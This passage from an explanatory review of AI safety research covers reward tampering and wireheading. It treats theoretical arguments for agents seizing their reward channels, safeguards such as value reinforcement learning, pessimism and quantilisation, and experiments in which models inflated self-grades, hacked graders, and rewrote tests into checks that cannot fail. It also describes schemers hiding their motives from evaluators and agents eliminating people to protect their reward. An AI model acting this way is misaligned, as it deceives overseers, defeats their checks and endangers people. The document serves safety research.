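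Finally, the agent must be able to test its reward channel without giving up much reward. A chess agent with some 20 legal moves has almost no way to run such a test. Cohen expects that an agent with many kinds of action available, and the intelligence to use them, could usually find one that sacrifices little reward. He concedes that the assumption fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, since a test takes up a larger share of the time it cares about.

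A small calculation shows how these assumptions interact. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by doing its task, a test costs it 0.1 once, and control of the camera would bring a reward of 1 at every step after the test. Let p be the probability it gives to the proximal hypothesis. With a discount factor of γ, the test is worthwhile if

p × 0.4γ/(1 − γ) > 0.1

At γ = 0.5, p has to exceed 25 per cent. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 2.8 per cent, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 0.25 per cent. A far-sighted agent will therefore test a hypothesis it considers very unlikely, but a chess program's bias could still put p below any of these thresholds.

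### From tampering to competition for resources

An agent that has covered its camera can still lose its reward if somebody removes the cover or switches off the computer. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent rewarded for human smiles that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could take the photograph away. The agent also has a reason to guard against more remote threats, such as a comet. The probability of losing the reward never reaches zero, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce it. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that people would have to compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth, including the energy they need to grow food.

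This step depends heavily on a long horizon. Suppose an extra precaution cuts the agent's chance of losing all reward from one in a million to one in ten million, and the agent otherwise receives its maximum reward of one point every second. If it counts a million years of reward equally, the precaution adds about 28 million points to its expected total. If it discounts by a factor of 0.99 per second, its whole future is worth at most 100 points and the precaution adds only about 0.00009, so almost any loss of reward along the way would outweigh it.

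The agent must also have no point at which it is satisfied and stops. A designer could in principle build an agent that stops once its reward is 99.9 per cent secure, but a maximiser goes on as long as any available action improves the odds. Cohen notes that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, and that it is unclear how to build this into an agent. Even a maximiser might stop eventually. Cohen says an agent almost certain of its reward would avoid untried actions, such as taking its own computer apart, in case something went wrong. Large new defences are also risky, and at some point the risk would exceed the protection gained, though people might have lost control long before then.

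One interviewer objected that an agent able to build comet defences could more easily hack the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut the agent down, so it would have to secure the memory cell just as it would have to secure the camera.

The two remaining assumptions are that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably take over the world, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would find out how. An interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to do this and failed. Cohen agreed that it is very hard, so the assumptions depend on the agent being much more capable than those groups. If it isn't, he expects the argument to fail altogether, because people would switch the agent off if it did anything that looked bad, so tampering would be a poor way to maximise long-term reward. Good behaviour by weaker agents is therefore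 little evidence against his prediction.

The other assumption is that an advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest it could win. Cohen considers this fairly obvious, but one objection is that people might have other AI systems on their side. He answers that those systems would also tamper if they could, so the advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for them all, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could make the same bargain. If designers gave them exactly opposite goals, he expects the balance to be unstable, since one might, for example, lose people's trust and with it most of its influence. His answer assumes that the defenders are also far-sighted reward maximisers, and a defender with a different kind of goal might well refuse.

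An agent that cares only about the next hour of reward has little time to take over anything, but this limit depends on a clock that the agent could tamper with. If it could break the clock within an hour and a half, a one-hour limit would leave a worryingly small margin. Cohen also proposes sealing the agent in a room with its human operator and ending the period it cares about whenever anyone opens the door. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving it high rewards, but it would gain nothing from events outside. The drawback is that people outside get only what the operator learns and can explain afterwards.

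### Value reinforcement learning

Another approach keeps the long horizon but changes what the reward means to the agent. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes value reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises an unknown utility function over states of the world and treats each reward as evidence about that function.

This change isn't enough, because the agent can manipulate the evidence. In a simplified version of the chess example, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two possible utility functions, which both give 0 to the neutral position. The first gives −1 to a loss and the second gives +1, and the agent assigns them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show a reward of 1, it will become certain that the second function is correct, and under that function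 losing is worth 1. An unconstrained agent therefore prefers this to the neutral position, which is worth 0, and so makes itself "learn" a goal that is easier to satisfy.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint that compares two of the agent's predictions:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will actually receive reward r in state s, taking any rigged sensors into account.
- C(r | s) is the probability of that reward according to the agent's beliefs about the true utility function.

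The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to. After a loss with a rigged sensor, a reward of 1 is certain, so B = 1. But only the second utility function gives 1 for a loss, so C = 1/3, and the constraint forbids the action. The constraint permits losing with an unrigged sensor, but that is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

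Their theorem is that, under this constraint, the value of an action a reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over states s and candidate utility functions u. Reward no longer appears in the formula. The agent can still learn, because the rewards it receives change its beliefs, but it can't choose an action in order to push those beliefs in a particular direction. By analogy, a decision to open the fridge shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should.

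They also tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, four ways of passing on or distorting the reward, and ten candidate utility functions. A standard agent always chose the distortion that showed the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent chose only permitted actions, and under most settings these actions included no distortion.

With this method, designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading, but they do have to provide a set of candidate utility functions and make the two predictions agree wherever the sensors are accurate. In the toy model, two states known to have accurate sensors were enough to do this, but Everitt and Hutter left open how to do it reliably in general. The candidates also mustn't include functions that assign value to a rigged sensor for its own sake, so designers have to exclude in advance the proximal hypothesis, which Cohen and colleagues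 expect an advanced agent to consider.

The theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It removes the motive for wireheading but does not rule out accidents. For instance, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, where both functions predict 0. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues later proved that an agent that treats reward as evidence can still fail.

### Learning the user's goal directly

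Direct learning removes the reward program from the agent's objective. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it never observes, and uses data from the user, such as instructions, corrections or demonstrations, as evidence of what that reward is. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function. If the user's data meets conditions like those for current-reward-function optimisation, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for the data is to make it more informative. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes straight to the user to find out what to collect.

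What the agent concludes from the evidence then depends on its initial beliefs and its likelihood function, which gives the probability of each possible message from the user under each possible goal. The designers must specify both. The agent can't learn the likelihood function from experience because it never sees the true goal. Suppose it initially gives rocks and diamonds a 50 per cent chance each of being the goal, and its likelihood function treats the user's messages as correct 90 per cent of the time. The message "rocks" raises its belief in rocks to 90 per cent. If somebody forged the message, the belief should stay at 50 per cent, but it will still rise to 90 per cent unless the designers allowed for forgery. Designers often assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of their goals, but tampered data may not fit that pattern.

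A wrong likelihood function can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Seeking more information can itself be dangerous, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates the user.

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's goal from the person's behaviour, has the same ambiguity as the box. Cohen points out that every recorded human action both affects the world and causes a record of human behaviour to enter the machine. An agent that mistakes producing the record for the purpose of the action would take control of the machine to keep such records coming. He thinks an agent might find this hypothesis less plausible than the corresponding one about reward.

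Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no likelihood function. The agent uses the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. On the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the reward for diamonds, and it collects diamonds. Tampering can't change what would have happened under the safe policy, so it doesn't help. But the agent has to learn how the user's corrections come about, and that process must work the same way in the imagined case as in the real one. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case.

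### Pessimism over several world-models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes the agent that Cohen designed to avoid risky tests. The agent assigns probabilities to many world-models, each of which predicts the results of the agent's actions. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and judges every plan by the worst result they predict.

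Suppose the agent in the box example has three world-models, and all of them predict 0.6 per step for ordinary work. They disagree about covering the camera:

| World-model | Probability | Predicted reward per step for covering the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is what the camera sees | 90% | 1 |
| Reward is the number on the box, which falls if the agent neglects its work | 8% | 0.2 |
| The cover breaks the camera | 2% | 0 |

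With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first model and covers the camera. With β = 0.95, it considers the first two, so it values covering the camera at 0.2 and keeps working. Because it never covers the camera, it never gets the evidence that would refute the distal hypothesis.

This much caution could prevent the agent from doing anything useful, so it sometimes lets a mentor, such as a person, act for it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least about as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism.

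Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and imagine a world-model that matches the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. No past observation can count against this model. If β is high enough to include it, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

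1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the initial probability of the true world-model, and c is the initial probability of the imagined model divided by w. If both w and c are 0.01, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.999999. A long period in which the mentor takes every action can raise w and so lower the required β.

The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe they fear, or even be able to recognise it. But the true world-model must be among those the agent considers, its models must be rich enough to detect the event, and the mentor must not cause the catastrophe. The agent also avoids beneficial events that have no precedent. The general form of the method is intractable. In the interview, Cohen praised a practical relative called RAMBO, in which one neural network is trained to maximise reward while another, the world-model, is trained to minimise it without contradicting past data.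 He thought a scaled-up version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman.

### Quantilisation

A quantiliser limits how hard the agent optimises. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), Jessica Taylor proposed the design for goals that leave out something the operators care about. For example, an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market might cause a crash.

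The designers start with a distribution of actions they consider reasonably safe, such as the actions people would take in the same situation. The quantiliser ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its probability in that distribution. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally. If people would tamper with the reward channel once in a million decisions, a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth (q = 0.1) does so at most once in 100,000, however much reward tampering would bring.

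This bound applies to a single choice. If the agent quantilises six actions in a row at q = 0.1, a six-step plan can become up to 10⁶ times as likely, so it is safer to quantilise whole plans. The human distribution must also be safe, since a quantiliser limits how much the motive for tampering can affect the agent's choice but doesn't remove that motive.

Cohen's main worry is that designers will have only a learned imitation of human behaviour. Even a good imitator is never quite certain, so in an unfamiliar situation it might assign a one-in-a-million probability to an action that no person would take. This hardly matters at q = 0.1. But if the designers want performance far above human level and set q to one in a trillion, that action alone can make up the entire top fraction, and the quantiliser becomes an ordinary maximiser. He suggests an imitator that assigns probability only to actions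 it is confident a person would take, and requests another demonstration when it is uncertain.

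## Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

The argument that an agent will wirehead assumes that the agent chooses its actions for the reward they bring. AIXI has that goal by definition, but nobody writes it into a language model. Training with reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores, and a desire for reward is only one of the tendencies that could lead to them.

### What a single update changes

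Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with reward does not generally produce an agent that pursues reward. Reward changes the parameters that produced an action, making the model more likely to act that way in similar situations. Suppose a robot gets reward for putting litter in a bin. Its computations while doing this are mostly about litter, so training strengthens rules such as "if there is litter straight ahead, reach for it", which the robot can follow without ever representing reward.

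The mathematics of a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly from the actions the agent tries, shows why. In the simplest version, each action has a score, and actions with higher scores are more probable. After the agent takes an action and receives reward R, the scores change as follows:

Action taken: score rises by α × R × (1 − π)

Every other action: score falls by α × R × π

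π is the action's probability before the update, and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 1, and the robot can pick up litter for a reward of 1, tamper with its reward channel for a reward of 10, or wait and get no reward. It picks up litter.

| Action | Reward it would bring | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up litter | 1 | 50% | +0.5 | 73.1% |
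| Wait | 0 | 49.9% | −0.499 | 26.9% |
| Tamper | 10 | 0.1% | −0.001 | 0.09% |

The 10 points for tampering don't enter the calculation, because the robot never received them. Tampering becomes slightly less likely. If the robot had tampered, the same rule would have raised the probability of tampering from 0.1 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. The effect of training therefore depends heavily on whether the agent ever tries tampering.

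Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward, but the proofs typically require the agent to keep trying every action. Turner replies that an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. People don't travel across the world to take a drug they have never tried, however rewarding it would be.

A robot that already cares about collecting litter also has a reason to avoid its reward button. It can work out that pressing the button would train it to press the button instead of collecting litter, so it would refuse for the same reason that a current-RF agent doesn't tamper with its reward function. On this view, greater intelligence makes tampering less likely if the agent acquires its other goals before it discovers the button.

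Turner's claim is about agents that reliably choose reward over a finished task when they can have only one. Reward hacking alone, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, doesn't show that a model would make that choice.

### Planning, selection and prior knowledge

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had earlier remarked that even experts talk loosely as if reinforcement-learning agents made plans to maximise future reward. But some agents do make such plans, by learning to predict the reward for each course of action and searching for the one with the highest predicted reward. If the litter robot worked this way and predicted 10 points for tampering, it would tamper at the first opportunity, without having tried it before. Whether it would predict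 this depends on what it has learned about the source of its reward, which is the same problem as the box and the camera.

Another reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should favour models that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for seeking anything that coincides with reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as strongly as agents that seek reward.

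In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) explain why these alternatives may not last. A varied training programme keeps producing tasks for which the model has no suitable habit. If the model can still predict what would score well and acts on that prediction, training strengthens whatever led it to do so. Faulty rewards also work against these alternatives. A model whose only goal is to write correct code loses reward whenever a test is wrong, while a model whose goal is to pass the tests does not.

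They also give reasons why this pressure may not be decisive. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, a set of narrower motives, perhaps one for each function, could score just as well. And many current models probably finish training without learning some of the hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. This is the same effect as in the litter robot's update.

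The strongest reply to the 2022 argument is that a language model has already read about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. Turner had asked why an untrained agent would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. A language model can think "the grader will probably check this" during its first coding task, and if the code scores well, training may strengthen that way of thinking. The model could therefore learn to seek reward on ordinary tasks and later tamper with the reward signal, even if it had never tried tampering before. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a true reward optimiser on its own.

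### Wanting reward and wanting to be deployed

A model that could learn to want reward could also learn to want something closely related. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses that name for models that want to be selected by the training and deployment process, or that want something which leads directly to selection. It describes three main types:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.
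- A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for its current action alone, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it.
- A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the system that does the work after training, even if it has to give up reward to get there.

The first two behave identically if a single reward arrives at the end and applies equally to every action, as is common in training language models. They can behave differently when rewards arrive during the episode, because a late action can't affect earlier rewards. A model that cares about one action at a time would also find it hard to carry out a long plan to seize its reward channel. A schemer, by contrast, wants something that deployment would help it get, such as long-term power.

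What Redwood calls an honest test distinguishes models that want reward from models that want deployment. Developers give a model real control over its own weights and training in an isolated container, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. They also tell it that they may not deploy a model that does this. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should take the reward anyway, since it doesn't care what happens afterwards. An influence-seeker should decline, to hide its motives and keep its chance of being deployed.

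The test works only if the model believes the offer. Training against bad results may also make matters worse, because a reward-seeker can learn to distrust such offers, and the models that survive may be influence-seekers or schemers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that many fitness-seekers would take little to satisfy, since developers could give them the reward they want. This argument applies least to influence-seekers. The paper also warns that a model's motives may change during deployment, for example if one copy adopts an ambitious goal and passes it to others through shared memory.

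These types are idealised, and Redwood expects real models to have mixed motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes the practical difficulty that models with very similar behaviour in training can act very differently in deployment.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as the grader, the process that scores a model's output, rewards what the developers intend, a model that wants to please the grader behaves just like one that wants to do what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This includes a model that pleases the grader for the sake of some further goal, but excludes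 the boat that circled a lagoon for points, because it had no concept of a grader.

To change what the model believed, the researchers trained it on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that treated a false claim as fact. Each claim was about which coding style one of four authorities preferred: the automated grader, users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European Union law. The claims covered choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, or two equivalent ways of building a list. None of the documents were meant to show a model following the preference, since the trained model might then simply copy that behaviour.

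Changing one belief at a time didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred style f and users preferred the opposite. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. If R is the share of solutions that use style f, the measure is

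gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of 0, however often it uses f. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows users has a gap of −1. A positive gap therefore counts as evidence of reward-seeking. For many results the researchers replaced R with its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a style that already appears in 95 per cent of solutions can't become much more common.

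They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please three different authorities. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the right authority every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

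They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from the training that built up its abilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew between the first and last checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

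The most striking result came from a test in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
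|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 per cent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect and made the model keep its promise, while believing that the leadership wanted honesty had little effect. The results followed the same pattern in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

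Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained on coding tasks until they cheated on the tests. For one of the coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention cheating, so these models had apparently learned something more general than a few ways to cheat.

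The o3 trend may simply reflect the late checkpoint remembering the documents more often, since it mentioned them more in its reasoning. The trend persisted when the researchers counted only answers in which the model recalled a preference correctly, but on ten of the task sets, at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers met that condition. The researchers also have not tested the grader against another authority closely tied to code, such as Python's official style guide, which would show whether the late checkpoint merely pays more attention to anything connected with programming. The evidence of a rise over training also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks.

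The results are good evidence that some models care about the grader's judgement, but they don't show that these models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense, because no model had to choose between a higher reward and a finished task. In the honesty test, the grader rewarded finishing the task.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but this proved unreliable. The o3 checkpoints still favoured the grader's preference, but the gaps didn't consistently grow over training. With gpt-5.5, a newer, safety-trained model, adding a one-line label to the user's message changed the gaps from 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour to 9 and 5 points against it. The researchers think that models increasingly recognise such prompts as tests. In one transcript, gpt-5.5 raised the possibility that the grader's stated preference was a trap.

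### Other evidence from 2026

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined o3's written reasoning for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over the same training run. Metagaming more broadly also increased, even on a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

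Later training had mixed effects. On the task of falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of answers at the late checkpoint to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. On a task where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. Where the rate fell, OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

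Such reasoning is also weak evidence of motive. A model may consider what a grader would reward and then ignore it, and the rate of successful reward hacking in training stayed very low over this period. A forum post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) describes a simpler experiment on the o3 checkpoints. The instructions asked for an even number, but a hint in the prompt indicated that an odd number would earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model, even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes still followed the hint after the prompt stated that this would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning.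 In some cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

One commenter thought that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would behave this way, since an influence-seeker or a schemer would avoid giving itself away for so little gain. Another replied that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers really wanted the odd number. It had also had no safety training by then, so it had little reason to think that misbehaviour would have consequences for it. If this is right, the experiment can't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means.

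Some evidence also comes from inside newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader that neither it nor the prompt had mentioned. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The experiment is stronger evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model valued the grader's approval or used what it knew about the grader to work out what the task required.

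### When a model first gains access to its reward channel

Suppose a model that has never tampered with its reward is given a coding task and allowed to edit the program that scores its work. On Turner's account, it will most likely do the task and leave the program alone, because training has never reinforced anything else. Quintin Pope has suggested that if such a model did take control of its reward, it might do so to stop further training from changing its values, rather than to get more reward.

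A planning agent that predicts more reward from editing the program should edit it at the first opportunity. So should a reward-on-the-episode seeker, if it believes that the access is real and that the edit will take effect in time. What it changes depends on its exact goal. According to Redwood Research, a model that seeks the reward used to update its weights would overwrite that value even if the logged score stayed low. But a model that aims to do well by the grader's standards might have no reason to write its own score. The contrastive belief test can't distinguish these two models, although only the first would wirehead.

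A model is hardest to predict when it has a mix of narrower motives. If training has rewarded the model for editing tests that blocked it, it may treat the scoring program as another such test and edit that too, even if it has no general desire for reward.

An influence-seeker or a schemer should leave the program alone as long as it expects developers to notice tampering, so it would look just like a model that cares only about the task. Restraint at the first opportunity is therefore weak evidence of good motives, but consistent tampering would be strong evidence against Turner's view. Turner would consider the prediction wrong if a system trained with standard reinforcement learning chose a higher reward signal over a finished task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the signal itself. Its developers must not have told it to maximise reward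 or trained it on examples of doing so.

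## Experiments in which agents could control their own reward

The easiest way to give a model control of its reward is to let it grade its own work. Africa and Ting did this with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to test whether the dominance lemma holds in practice. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence each.

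### Models that grade their own answers

Each model trained under three conditions:

- In the control condition it only answered, and its reward was an outside measure of how good the answer was.
- In the "honest" condition it also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward ignored the grade.
- In the self-grade condition, the grade was the reward.

Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

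In the self-grade condition, where Llama's grade set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the self-grade condition, it was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. In the honest condition, where the grade did not affect the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 for summaries, roughly three-fifths of the self-grade level, but close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. The honest condition did not train the models to grade accurately, because a wrong grade did not lower their reward.

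Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work has a lower expected reward there, which makes the certain reward from a high grade more attractive. A simpler explanation is that grades can't exceed 1, so a model that judges 80 per cent of film reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.2. The accuracy measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words shared with a reference summary, so even a good summary can score far below 1. Some of the 0.55 inflation may therefore reflect a strict measure more than an overconfident model.

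Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. However, correct answers earned no reward in the self-grade condition, so Mistral may simply have kept a skill that training did not discourage.

The experiment shows that training reinforces grade inflation when grades are rewards. It reveals little about how a model would weigh tampering against a task, because doing the task no longer brought any reward and the model didn't have to discover anything to tamper. Africa and Ting also warn that ignoring the grades may not stop more capable models from inflating them, because such models might do so to influence developers' decisions about deployment.

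### A capped reward and a reset button

In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), agents could still earn reward by doing the task, and the reward they could get by tampering was limited. They worked in DoorKey, a small simulated grid where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal quickly earned them almost 1 point.

The agents also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need was a number h from 0 to 1. It started at 0.5, grew slightly at every step and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. Metoyer combined the needs into a single "drive":

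D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

At each step, the agent earned a relief reward equal to the fall in D, or lost reward if D rose. Some agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero. The needs are inputs to the reward program, so pressing the button is input tampering.

The relief reward has a cap, which follows from adding up an episode of T steps:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

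The intermediate drive values cancel in the sum, leaving the starting drive minus the final drive. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and the final drive can't be negative, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 from relief, with or without the button. Discounting doesn't raise this limit. The first press at the start of an episode earns the full 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step for seven steps, the drive rises to about 0.006. The agent loses that much reward as the drive rises, and a second press only restores it.

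An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75 in total. For comparison, Metoyer found the shortest solution for each of 200 DoorKey layouts and replayed it with one button press at the start and, where it helped, another just before the goal. The total was at least 1.46 in every layout. The best policy presses the button once or twice and also completes the task.

The trained agents did not find it. Metoyer trained 20 agents in each of four settings, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) over two million steps. The settings differed in how fast the needs grew and in whether training rescaled its learning signal. With the button, 2 of 80 agents learned to solve the task. Without the button, 71 of 80 did, from the same random starting points. In a second task, with a locked door and a ball to collect, none of the 20 agents succeeded with the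 button and all 20 did without it.

The relief reward itself helped. In one setting, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey with the task reward alone, and all 20 solved it with the relief reward added. When agents also had the button, which let them fill the satisfaction signal themselves, only 1 of 20 solved it, fewer than with the task reward alone.

This is a failure of learning, because the agents would have earned more reward by also solving the task. When Metoyer replayed the final agents on the 200 layouts, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the relief cap, but their total reward of about 0.7 was less than half of what the best solutions earned. A perfect reward maximiser would have tampered and then gone to the goal. The argument that tampering earns more reward than the task therefore can't explain why these agents failed.

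Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An untrained agent that chooses at random among seven actions presses the button about 91 times in a full episode. This may keep its needs so low that it collects most of the cap before it has learned anything. The goal reward is rare by comparison, and frequent small changes in relief may obscure it. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at least once. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to get there before their success declined.

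It is debatable whether the agents were wireheading. Their final policies chose almost uniformly at random among seven actions. When the needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less than the 14 per cent expected by chance. When the needs grew faster, they pressed it on 19 to 27 per cent. Metoyer's more cautious summary is that the algorithm fails to learn the task, leaves the policy diffuse and adjusts how often the agents press the button to how fast the needs grow.

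Charging for each press solved the problem:

| Price per press | Agents that solved the task (of 20) | Median share of steps spent pressing | Agents averaging at least one press per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 0 |

In a simplified grid, the optimal agent stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011, because an agent that also solves the task gains barely more than that from the button. At a penalty of 0.1, an agent that pressed at random would lose about 9 points per episode, far more than the 0.75 it could gain from relief. Metoyer had predicted that the agents would keep pressing at this penalty and keep failing, but they did neither. They still learned more slowly than agents without a button. Outside a simulation, designers can penalise only the tampering they can detect.

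These results come from two small grids and essentially one configuration of PPO. Metoyer didn't vary the part of the algorithm that rewards randomness, which could matter a great deal because the failing policies are nearly random. The button was also always available. Still, the result is a warning for designers who would cap each of several objectives. A cap limits the incentive to exploit an objective but doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the rest of its task.

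### Coding models that could rewrite their tests

In both of these experiments, tampering was one of the ordinary actions available to the agent. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward after learning milder kinds of cheating. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, then tested them in one where they could rewrite their own reward function. Some models did so without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, but neither retraining the models to stop gaming the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated it.

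More recent work gave models the chance to tamper with their reward during training, when successful tampering would be reinforced. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. A model earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if the code passed every test. It could also tamper with its reward function by overwriting the code that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested this.

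Training passed through three phases, in all five runs of each model:

1. For about the first ten steps, many answers rewrote the test function. Most of them gained nothing, because the new version contained real checks that the model's own code failed.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that they returned to rewriting the test function, but now replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. This soon dominated training.

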